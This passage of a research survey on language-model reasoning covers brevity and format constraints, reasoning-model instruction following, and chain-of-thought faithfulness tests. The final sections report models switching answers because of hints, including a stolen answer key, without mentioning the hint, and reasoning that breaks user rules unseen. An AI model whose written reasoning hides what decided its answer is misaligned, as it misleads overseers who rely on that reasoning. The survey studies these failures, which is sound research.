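| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.7% | 32.5% (141) | 24.2% (75) |

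With examples, the two large models kept most of their accuracy and wrote about 80% less. GPT-4o's average reply time fell from 4.2 seconds to 1.0. The four small models scored 8 to 27 points lower than with a full chain of thought, but still far higher than with direct answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that models rarely see such drafts in training. If so, a small model has to work out both how to shorten a step and how to solve it.

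Easier tasks gave better results. On questions about whether a sentence about sports is plausible, Claude's replies shrank from 189 tokens to 14 and its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3%. The paper's headline figure of 7.6% of the tokens comes from this task. GPT-4o saved only about half its tokens on the same questions, because its full chains of thought were only 29 tokens long. How much a model can save depends on how much it would otherwise have padded its answer.

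*Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) objects that some steps need more than five words, and that a model might write more steps to make up for shorter ones. Extra steps did not cancel the saving in length in any of Xu and colleagues' tests. The fixed limit is a more serious concern, because Claude, when given no examples, answered barely more questions correctly with drafts than with direct answers.

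### The least a problem needs

When Lee, Che and Peng plotted accuracy against response length, the results for almost all of their 31 instructions fell near a single curve. Telling the model to use bullet points, leave out spaces or write in Chinese made little difference to accuracy except by changing how many tokens it wrote. To explain this, the researchers examined each question separately. On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the right answer with nearly every instruction that led it to write more than about 53 tokens, and the wrong answer with the rest.

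They call this threshold the question's token complexity. If τ is the threshold for a given model and question, their hypothesis is:

the answer is right if, and only if, the reply has at least τ tokens

For each question, they chose the threshold τ that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 90% and 97% of replies then fell on the correct side, depending on the model and the test. These figures are less impressive than they sound because they fitted each threshold to the same replies they used to check it, and a question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, fits some threshold perfectly.

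The hypothesis gives an estimate of how many tokens are wasted. On a set of 500 competition problems, GPT-4o averaged 635 tokens when it thought step by step and 505 when told to be concise. If it used the minimum on each problem it can solve, and almost nothing on the others, it would average about 172. No instruction came close, because a prompt that applies one limit to every question is too tight for some and too loose for others. Lee, Che and Peng found that a program able to check answers would help a great deal. An application could then ask for a short reply first and allow a longer one only if the check failed.

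Length can't be the whole explanation, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 91.4% of the school problems with 40-token drafts when it had seen examples, but only 65.5% with 74-token drafts when it hadn't. The minimum therefore depends on both the question and how well the model can compress its steps. The instructions that fell on one curve were short requests about style and length, and none of them taught the model how to write a good draft.

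There is also a theoretical reason to expect a minimum. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that in an idealised model of a transformer, some problems need a number of reasoning tokens that grows at least in proportion to the input. Two examples are deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list and deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. For problems like these, any fixed token limit will be too low once the input is long enough. The proof doesn't give the minimum for any particular school problem.

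### Does brevity make large models better?

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that brevity can greatly raise accuracy. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five common tests. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models, limiting answers to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from about 40% to 66%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84% to 81%.

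Hakim's explanation is that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had failed them, so the study is weak evidence for this explanation. Any change to the prompt gives those models a second attempt, so even an edit unrelated to length would probably have improved their results somewhat. Software may also have had more trouble extracting answers from long replies. The gap was widest, at 71 points, on a set of easy science questions, where poor reasoning from a very large model would be surprising.

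A better test would use the short prompt on all 1,485 problems, including the 715 where large models did better than small ones. The 26-point gain shows that brevity can correct some failures, but not that it helps in general. Even among the selected problems, the short prompt made large models fall slightly further behind small ones on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

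Programs that use a model's answers often need them in a fixed format such as JSON. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. Another option is to enforce the format through constrained decoding. Before each token is chosen, the software sets the probability of every token the format doesn't allow to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

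Suppose the layout requires a letter next, but the model gives a 70% probability to a word that would begin an explanation, 18% to A and 12% to B. The software rules out that word, which leaves A with 18 ÷ 30 = 60% and B with 40%. The layout therefore makes the model choose a letter without the reasoning it would probably have written first.

Now suppose the model has already written its reasoning, and gives 90% to A, 2% to B and 8% to a chatty phrase. After the software removes the phrase, A's probability rises to 90 ÷ 92, or about 98%, so in this case enforcement has only improved the answer.

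Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove the general version of the second case. For an answer of one token, it comes down to:

probability of the right answer when enforced = (its probability without enforcement) ÷ Z

Z is the total probability of all the tokens that the layout allows. It can't exceed 1, so dividing by it can't make the right answer less likely. For an answer of several tokens, Z is the product of the totals at each token. The proof requires the same prompt, the same reasoning and a layout that permits the right answer. It also counts a right answer in the wrong layout as a failure, which is reasonable if a program has to read the answer. If the layout restricts the reasoning too, the right answer can become more or less likely.

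### "Let Me Speak Freely?" and its rebuttal

The best-known evidence that formats do harm comes from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They asked five models to solve school word problems, join the last letters of several names (a task called Last Letter) and track swapped objects. They also gave the models four classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. They used nine versions of each prompt to reduce the influence of any one phrasing.

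The table gives accuracy on the school problems for four of the models. In the last column, the prompt also specified which fields the JSON should have. None of these conditions enforced the format.

| Model | Free text | "Reply in JSON" | JSON with set fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
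| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Claude's drop probably comes mostly from unreadable JSON rather than worse reasoning. About 60% of its JSON replies to these problems contained errors that stopped a program from reading them, which is close to the size of the drop. Such errors explain little of GPT-3.5's loss of about 25 points, since almost all of its JSON was readable.

Tam and colleagues also tried JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON. It often did worst on the reasoning tasks. On the classification tasks, it did about as well as free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it limited the models to the permitted answers. When a model first answered freely and then converted its answer into the format, accuracy was nearly the same as with free text.

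The rebuttal came from .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so has a commercial interest in the result. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the free-text and JSON prompts differed in more than format, so the comparison did not isolate the format's effect. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included the words "must use the tool" but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields.

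Kurt's other main objection was to the parser. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to find the final answer in each reply, and called it a perfect text parser. Kurt scored the same set of their recorded free-text replies to Last Letter in three ways, so any difference came entirely from the scoring. The score was 35% with a strict search for the requested wording, 57% with the language model, and 61% with a more flexible search.

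Kurt then reran all three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with prompts that described the format.

| Task | Format not enforced | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Swapped objects | 41% | 44% |

On Last Letter, both figures come from the same JSON prompt. With a free-text prompt, the model scored 68% with enforcement and 65% or 66% without it, depending on how Kurt searched for the answer.

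These results undermine the claim that enforcement harms reasoning in Llama 3 8B, but they give weaker support to Kurt's claim that enforcement improves performance. Last Letter has 150 questions, so a four-point gain means six more correct answers. Kurt also tested only one model, whereas Tam and colleagues found large differences between models. An independent blog post on dylancastillo.co, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the rebuttal compelling for Llama 3 8B but did not treat the question as settled.

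Tam and colleagues' own results for GPT-4o mini suggest that the original conclusion is too broad. Strictly enforcing a set of fields lowered the model's score by three points on the school problems and one point on the swapped objects, and raised it by three points on Last Letter. Rewording the prompt changed its scores by about as much.

### What later tests found

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding, by keeping the prompt the same and switching constrained decoding on or off. The paper tested JSON and three other formats on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. In six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

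Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and some of their scores on logic puzzles rose. GPT-5.4 nano had trouble only when software enforced a format other than JSON. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points under enforced XML, a similar layout that uses tags. It filled the answer field with phrases about how to solve the problem instead of solving it. The researchers think its training covered JSON but not the other layouts.

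Requiring a format may lower accuracy by changing how much a model reasons. In 71% of about 110,000 pairs of replies, the reply in the required format was shorter, typically by 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often when the format had made the reply much shorter or much longer. Some of these changes were due to chance, though. About a quarter of right answers turned wrong under the formats, but average accuracy fell by only about four points, so many wrong answers must have turned right.

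*Capacity, Not Format* included a long prose prompt that requested the same analysis as the long JSON prompt. On 100 hard competition problems, the results were:

| Model | Short prompt | Long prose prompt | Long JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra demands lowered the two weaker models' scores by 8 or 9 points, and requiring JSON lowered them by another 19 to 28. Most of Haiku's JSON loss came from the token cap. GPT-4o mini never hit the cap, and raising it barely helped. The paper's explanation is that keeping track of brackets and fields competes with solving the problem, and that Sonnet has enough capacity for both. The conclusion about Sonnet is shaky, because two later runs of a similar JSON test gave 60% and 63%, while the first gave 93%. The paper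 attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers.

To test format enforcement separately from its effect on reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues had models solve Last Letter in free text, then had a second model extract the answer from the same reasoning with and without enforcement. All six models did better with enforcement, by about 3 to 6 points. The wording of the prompt mattered far more. For example, Qwen3.5 9B averaged 77% when it reasoned inside JSON, with a standard deviation of 27 points across prompt versions and runs.

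The shared remedy in these studies is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. In *The Format Tax*, using a second call to reformat a free-form answer significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, applies the remedy within one reply. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and the software enforces the format only after that.

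### Where the answer goes

Both JSON replies below have the same two fields. They are invented answers to the question about a train that leaves at 09:40, arrives at 13:15 and stops for 25 minutes. The right answer is A, 3 h 10 min.

```json
{
  "reasoning": "09:40 to 13:15 is 3 h 35 min. Minus 25 min is 3 h 10 min.",
  "answer": "A"
}
```

```json
{
  "answer": "B",
  "reasoning": "09:40 to 13:15 is 3 h 35 min. Minus 25 min is 3 h 10 min."
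}
```

The order of fields in a JSON reply can affect the answer because the model writes from top to bottom. A developer may not care about the order, since a program usually looks up fields by name. If the reasoning comes first, "3 h 10 min" is already in the text when the model chooses a letter. If the answer comes first, the model has to choose from the prompt alone. The subtraction then comes too late to change B, and the program doesn't read the correction. The model might also write reasoning that supports B, which would make the reply look more consistent without making it more accurate.

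In "Let Me Speak Freely?", GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on Last Letter in JSON mode than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode reply gave the answer before the reason, so the test measured direct answers rather than the reasoning in JSON they had meant to measure. Kurt's template put the reasoning field first and included a filled-in example, which may explain part of his better results.

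Leaving out the reasoning field can have a similar effect. In *Capacity, Not Format*, GPT-4o solved 56% of the competition problems in free text, 17% in a JSON layout with only an answer field, and 59% when the layout also had one reasoning field. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90% with the answer-only layout. Nothing enforced that layout, so Haiku probably reasoned before it wrote the JSON. When GPT-4o mini had to submit its answer through a function call, a reply that passes values straight to a program, it wrote no reasoning beforehand and scored 10%, down from 60% in free text.

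None of these accuracy tests changed only the order. The housing survey by Cai and colleagues came closer, but its questions had no right answers, so the size of the accuracy loss from order alone is still uncertain. That loss should be close to the loss from direct answering.

The order of the fields matters less if the model thinks before the visible reply. A reasoning model can work out 3 h 10 min in its thinking, so writing the letter first does no harm. In *The Format Tax*, switching on thinking nearly removed the average loss from formats on the reasoning tests, although 11 of 72 comparisons got worse.

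### Steps and the words around them

Limits on length, format and order make answers worse when they remove a step the answer depends on. A draft solution to the lollipop problem leaves out the boy, his friend and the phrase "let's think through this" but keeps the subtraction, while an answer-only layout leaves out the subtraction too. This is why a five-word limit could shorten Claude's replies about sports by more than 90% with no loss of accuracy, while the same limit, given without examples, lowered its score on school mathematics by 25 points.

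Token counts don't always show how much reasoning an answer contains. With the long JSON prompt, GPT-4o mini wrote 852 tokens, compared with 752 in free text, but solved far fewer problems. The JSON layout required a restatement of the problem, a list of known values and a description of the approach, which all add words without necessarily adding a reasoning step.

*Capacity, Not Format* classifies the errors on 81 problems that models solved in free text but failed in the long JSON layout. In 20 of Haiku's 35 failures, the reasoning was missing steps, some of them no doubt because of the cap. GPT-4o usually kept the right approach, but 12 of its 21 failures were arithmetic errors. Missing steps don't explain all the failures, and a demanding layout may also cause more mistakes in the steps a model does write.

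Constraints can also add useful steps. The long JSON layout raised Haiku's score on law questions by 15 points, apparently because it led the model to consider each option in turn. But it lowered the score on physics questions by 13 points. In *The Format Tax*, a small Nvidia model tended to start logic puzzles by filling in a table before working out the clues. A JSON reasoning field made it go through the clues in order, and it solved more of the puzzles. Before adding a constraint, a developer can read a few of the model's unconstrained replies and mark the lines the answer depends on. If the constraint keeps those lines in the right order, it will probably do little harm.

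## Do reasoning models follow instructions about their reasoning?

Reasoning models follow instructions about the reply much more often than instructions about the thinking that comes before it. In a 2025 test of six open-weight models, compliance averaged 57% in the reply and 16% in the thinking. An instruction such as "answer only" may therefore shorten what the user reads without removing the reasoning behind it.

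### Thinking and reply

A reasoning model first writes its thinking and then a reply to the user, with special markers separating the two. The reply can depend on everything in the thinking.

If the train question is followed by "Reply with one letter and nothing else", the model can do the subtraction in its thinking and then reply "A". The reply obeys the instruction, but it isn't a direct answer.

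An experiment on a reasoning model therefore has two things to vary, which gives four combinations:

| Thinking | Explanation in the reply | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Direct answering |
| Off | Before the answer | An ordinary chain of thought, written in the reply |
| On | None | Thinking alone |
| On | Before the answer | Thinking, then more reasoning in the reply |

A researcher can measure what thinking adds by asking for an answer without an explanation and comparing the results with thinking on and off. If thinking stays on and only the explanation changes, the difference will probably be small, as it was when Meincke and colleagues told three reasoning models to think step by step. Researchers also need to state whether they read the thinking or the reply, since a hint can appear in the thinking but not in the reply.

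### Settings outside the prompt

Developers provide settings that change a model's thinking without changing the prompt. A thinking switch turns thinking on or off. An effort level is a label such as "low" or "high" that guides how much the model thinks, and a token budget is a target number of thinking tokens. The table shows what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered in the second half of 2026, based on their guides for programmers, such as Anthropic's *Thinking*.

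| Developer | Main settings | Models whose thinking users can't fully switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thinking switch; effort from "low" to "max" | Claude Opus 5.5; the Fable and Mythos models |
| OpenAI | Effort from "none" to "max" | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Google | Thinking level from "minimal" to "high"; token budget for Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3 models; Gemini 2.5 Pro |

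OpenAI let users of the earlier GPT-5.6 set the effort to "none", but GPT-6 Astra rejects that setting with an error. Several of the strongest models have no setting that guarantees a direct answer. Google's "minimal" level, on the models that accept it, doesn't guarantee that thinking is off either.

When a request leaves out the reasoning setting, different models may use different defaults. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, lists "none" as the default for GPT-5.1 and "medium" for most earlier models. Claude Opus 4.8 thinks only if the request turns thinking on, but Claude Opus 5 thinks by default. Someone who repeats an old experiment and changes only the model's name could get reasoning instead of direct answers without noticing.

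Anthropic's effort levels change the length of the reply and the use of tools as well as the thinking, according to Anthropic's *Effort*, which calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". If a model does worse at low effort, the cause could be less thinking, a shorter explanation or fewer tool calls. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* introduces a separate setting for the length of the reply, called verbosity, which lets a researcher ask for a shorter reply without asking for less thinking.

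Token budgets aren't exact either. Google warns that a model may go over or under its budget. A cap on total output is strict, but it covers both the thinking and the reply, so a model can reach the cap before it writes anything the user can see. OpenAI advises people new to its reasoning models to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

The prompt can still influence how often a model thinks. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends the instruction "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage thinking on a single message, but warns that it doesn't work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic suggests lowering the effort level before trying such wording. Recent Claude models that are allowed to think assess each request and may skip thinking on simple ones, even at the highest effort level. A free-reasoning condition with such a model can therefore include some direct answers, mostly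 to the easier questions.

### Skipping the thinking

Researchers can prevent an open-weight model from thinking without relying on it to follow an instruction. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) wrote the start of the model's output themselves. They put only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" between the thinking markers, and the model continued with its reply.

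The model could still write a step-by-step solution in that reply. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, started the reply with "The answer is" and left room only for a number. Ma and colleagues compared solutions written after thinking with solutions written without it, so their results don't show how well reasoning models answer directly.

Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek had made it by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model on text from its larger reasoning model, R1. They used seven sets of problems:

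- three from mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023);
- the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, which has harder competition problems;
- LiveCodeBench, a programming test;
- MiniF2F and ProofNet, which ask for proofs in a formal language that software can check.

With no limit on length, the model did about as well on the two proof tests when it skipped the thinking, and it wrote less than a third as many tokens. On the other five tests, a single attempt was more likely to succeed with thinking.

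Ma and colleagues then compared answering with and without thinking at equal token budgets. When the output reached a set number of tokens, the software inserted "Final Answer:" and the model had to answer at once. At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. Skipping the thinking generally gave better results below about 3,000 tokens, but at around 3,500, thinking was better on a single attempt. On LiveCodeBench, thinking did better even at low budgets. Skipping it hardly shortened the output there, perhaps because the model did much of the same reasoning in its reply.

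The cap probably explains much of the advantage at low budgets. This model's thinking includes false starts and checks, so it may use up 700 tokens before reaching a solution. A model that goes straight to the solution is more likely to finish. The comparison is useful to someone limited to 700 tokens per question, but it doesn't show that completed thinking is worthless.

Ma and colleagues also counted how often at least one of several attempts was right. By this measure, the model without thinking matched the model with thinking on every test when given enough attempts, as many as 64 on the smallest sets. When both used the same number of tokens, the model without thinking did better from the second attempt on. A right answer among many attempts is much more useful when a program can reliably pick it out. On the formal proofs, running many short attempts at once and keeping one that passed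 the program's check took about a seventh of the time and a quarter of the tokens that thinking took.

The experiment also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, a similar model without the reasoning training. On the two AIME sets, LiveCodeBench and the proof tests, it did significantly worse than the reasoning model did with its thinking skipped. Reasoning training therefore seems to improve a model's solutions even when the model skips its thinking.

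*AdaptThink* (2025) simplified the method by leaving the thinking empty. Thinking helped notably only on hard problems, and the model could do better without it on simpler ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models to choose whether to think.

### Rules for the thinking itself

An instruction can also allow reasoning but set rules for it. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models follow such rules. It paired each of 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with one rule. The rule could require a particular language, a word limit, a fixed closing sentence, JSON, capital letters or no commas. Programs checked whether the reasoning complied.

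Each of the six models answered every question twice. One prompt applied the rule to the model's thinking, and the other asked for reasoning in the reply and applied the rule there. On average, the models followed the rule 15.6% of the time in their thinking and 57.3% of the time in their replies. Qwen3-235B had the highest compliance in its replies, at 78.7%, compared with 25.0% in its thinking.

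In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason in fewer than five words and asked for 10 + 5. It began its thinking by restating the instruction, which already exceeded the limit. It then gave the right answer, so a researcher who saw only the reply would have had no reason to suspect that it had broken the instruction.

Some of the compliance was probably accidental. Of the 52 language rules, 14 required English, so a model that always thought in English would have complied with 27% of them. All six models scored above 27%, but only the higher scores are good evidence that a model was following the instructions. DeepSeek-R1 followed every language rule, so it must have changed language when told to. Some ordinary thinking would also have met the word limits. Kwon and colleagues set them at a length that GPT-OSS-120B, the briefest of the six, stayed under about a fifth of the time when given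 no limit. The rules requiring JSON and capital letters are much harder to follow by accident, and no model's thinking ever followed either one.

The prompt's wording may explain some of the apparent noncompliance in the thinking. It asked the model to format "your reasoning" without mentioning a separate thinking section, so a model could have applied the rule to an explanation in its reply. That would still be a failure for someone who wanted to control the thinking, but clearer wording might make it less common.

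When a model's thinking broke a rule, Kwon and colleagues also showed it the earlier attempt, told it that it had not followed the instructions, and asked again. This raised average compliance by 16.6 points, but every model stayed below 45%. The gain was largest for word limits, though this may not reflect better instruction following, because the second attempt often needed less thinking with the first already in the prompt.

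Compliance is probably low because reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers, and developers have paid little attention to whether the thinking follows the user's rules. To see whether training could raise compliance, Kwon and colleagues rewrote the thinking in a set of examples so that it obeyed the rules, then trained GPT-OSS-20B on them. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while the accuracy of its answers fell from 77% to 73%. With more examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

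These figures describe open-weight models from 2025. Most earlier models seldom followed instructions about what their thinking may contain, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, followed them much more often.

### Checking that the constraint worked

If a model ignores an instruction to reason less, an experiment measures only the effect of changing the prompt. If the model follows the instruction only some of the time, the experiment can underestimate the effect of reasoning. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when it reasons and 50% when it doesn't. If it is told not to reason but still does on a random 80% of the questions, its accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. The instruction lowers accuracy by 6 points, but removing the reasoning entirely would lower it by 30.

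Discarding the answers where the model didn't follow the instruction can create a different error. In all six models that Kwon and colleagues tested, compliance tended to be lower on the question sets where the model was less accurate, though this pattern is uncertain because there were only five sets. The invented example below shows how such a pattern could cause an error. A model answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and an instruction to think briefly has no effect on its accuracy.

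| Answers counted | Easy, right | Hard, right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, all answers | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 65% |
| Told to be brief, all answers | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 65% |
| Told to be brief, obedient answers only | 36 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 80% |

The apparent 15-point gain in accuracy from brevity arises only because most of the hard questions have dropped out. A fairer comparison would use the free-reasoning answers to the same 50 questions, and about 80% of those answers would also be right.

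It is simple to check whether a model followed an instruction about how much to think. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report how many thinking tokens a request used, so a researcher can publish the typical number for each condition next to the accuracy. A count of zero doesn't establish that the model answered directly, since it may have written its steps in the reply, as it did in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. A person or a program also has to check the part of the reply that comes before the answer.

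Rules about language or format are harder to check because researchers need to read the thinking itself. Kwon and colleagues left out closed models for this reason. Anthropic and Google return summaries at most, and Anthropic uses a different model to write them, so a summary may not keep the original's language or layout. OpenAI doesn't show the reasoning tokens to programmers. Outside researchers can measure how much an instruction reduced these models' thinking, but they can't verify that the remaining thinking followed the requested form.

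A developer who only wants to know whether to add "answer directly" to a prompt can skip most of this. What matters then is accuracy over all replies, whether or not they follow the instruction, because users will get both kinds.

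## Does the written reasoning show what decided the answer?

Written reasoning shows what decided the answer only some of the time. A hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought, and on easy questions a model usually gives the same answer when researchers cut the chain short. How often the reasoning mentions a hint's influence depends on the model, the hint and who judges the text. Published figures for DeepSeek-R1 alone range from 39% to 95%.

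### Two kinds of test

A hint test puts a known influence into the prompt and checks whether the chain of thought reports it. With the train question, it would go like this:

1. The model answers the plain question and picks A (3 h 10 min), the right answer.
2. It answers again with "A professor of transport thinks the answer is B" in the prompt.
3. If it still picks A, the researchers set the question aside. If it switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch.
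4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought that led to B and decides whether it gives the professor's opinion as a reason.

The verbalization rate is the share of switched answers whose chain passes the last step.

A damage test leaves the prompt alone and alters the chain of thought:

1. The model writes "09:40 to 13:15 is 3 h 35 min. Minus 25 min is 3 h 10 min."
2. The researchers cut the chain after the first sentence, replace it with dots, or insert a mistake such as "Minus 50 min is 2 h 45 min."
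3. The model gives a final answer with the altered chain in front of it.
4. If the mistake moves the answer from A to D (2 h 45 min), the answer depended on the written subtraction. If the model still picks A, it didn't need that step.

The two tests can disagree about the same chain. Suppose the model switches to B and writes that time spent at a station counts as moving. If deleting that sentence changes the answer back to A, the answer depended on the text, and the chain passes the damage test. But it fails the hint test, because a reader couldn't tell from it that the professor influenced the answer.

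### What damage does to an answer

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the damage tests that later researchers have copied. Their main model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions after writing chains of reasoning that averaged four sentences. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the answer differed from the one given after the whole chain. The score is roughly the average share of answers that differed, so 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer. They also inserted mistakes into the chains and scored the effect in the same way.

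| Question set | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
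| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| School science, harder (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| School science, easier (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing the chain of reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three science sets and more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems. On the logic questions, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so a chain can decide an answer without making it more accurate.

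To insert mistakes, the researchers had a separate model write a wrong version of one sentence, then let the tested model continue from there. One problem asked for 24% of 30%. When the inserted mistake changed 24 to 20, the tested model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and then picked 4.67% instead of the right answer, 7.2%. The separate model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so some of the chains counted as damaged may have contained no mistake, and the scores in that column may be slightly too low.

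Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests for hidden reasoning. In the first, they replaced the chain with dots, and the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly, although some models from 2026 do gain a little from filler. In the second, they had a model reword the chains without seeing the questions, in case the exact phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss, and accuracy hardly changed.

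Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, models relied less on the chain when they were larger and when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies little on its reasoning when it can answer the question without it. If so, readers will learn less from the chain about what decided the answer as models get better at answering directly.

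An unchanged answer doesn't prove the written reasoning is false, though. Someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 can still write out a correct multiplication. Lanham and colleagues likewise note that post-hoc rationalization, or reasoning that comes after the answer is settled, can still be accurate, but that there is less reason to trust it.

A prompt can make the answer depend more on the written reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), corrupting the reasoning changed models' answers most often when they had answered subquestions separately, and least often when they had written an ordinary chain of thought. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four of these tests to reasoning in different languages and argues that faithfulness is higher in languages with fewer resources, such as training text. That would fit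 the results on model size, since a model probably relies more on written steps in a language it handles less well.

### How often models admit a hint

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares three reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training on the hint test, using MMLU questions. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", so the ordinary models also wrote a chain of thought. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 verbalized it in 59% of its switched answers. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, did so in 7%.

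The judge passed a chain only if it described how the hint changed the choice, so repeating the hint wasn't enough. One chain that passed, from Qwen's reasoning model QwQ, first favoured the right answer to a question about an ancient culture, then switched to the professor's answer, citing respect for the professor's choice.

| Hint | QwQ | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
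|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A wrong answer attributed to the model itself | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The black square works because the prompt begins with easy questions in which a square marks the correct option. When the user instead replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", no model gave that remark as its reason more than a tiny fraction of the time. Chua and Evans suspect that models treat some influences as more acceptable to mention than others, and deferring to a professor looks better than giving in to a user's doubts.

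Reasoning models write chains of thought two to five times as long, so they might mention hints only because they mention so much. To check this, Chua and Evans also counted cases where a chain credited a hint that had not changed the answer. The reasoning models still did much better overall when the score included these false alarms. Some changes in answer are also unrelated to the hint, since models change 1% to 5% of their answers through chance or small differences in the prompt.

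When Chua and Evans instructed models in the system prompt to "include all relevant factors in your reasoning", the ordinary models did not become significantly more likely to mention what had influenced their answers.

Later results for reasoning models vary widely. According to *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six types of hint on MMLU and GPQA questions, and found verbalization rates of 25% and 39%. *Lie to Me* tested the same six types on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Five of the types produced 10,276 switched answers. The sixth moved the target option to position A, which leaves no text for a chain of thought to refer to. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain relied on the hint.

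| Hint | Switched answers | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

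The overall rate was 69.7%. Grader hints and stolen answers pull it up because they account for 59% of the switched answers. If each type of hint counted equally, the rate would be about 63%.

Models' written reasoning was least likely to mention the influence of social pressure, either from a professor or from an answer the model had supposedly given before. *Lie to Me* had predicted that subtle hints, such as data tags, would be mentioned least. The reasoning mentioned using a stolen answer key much more often than sticking with a previous answer.

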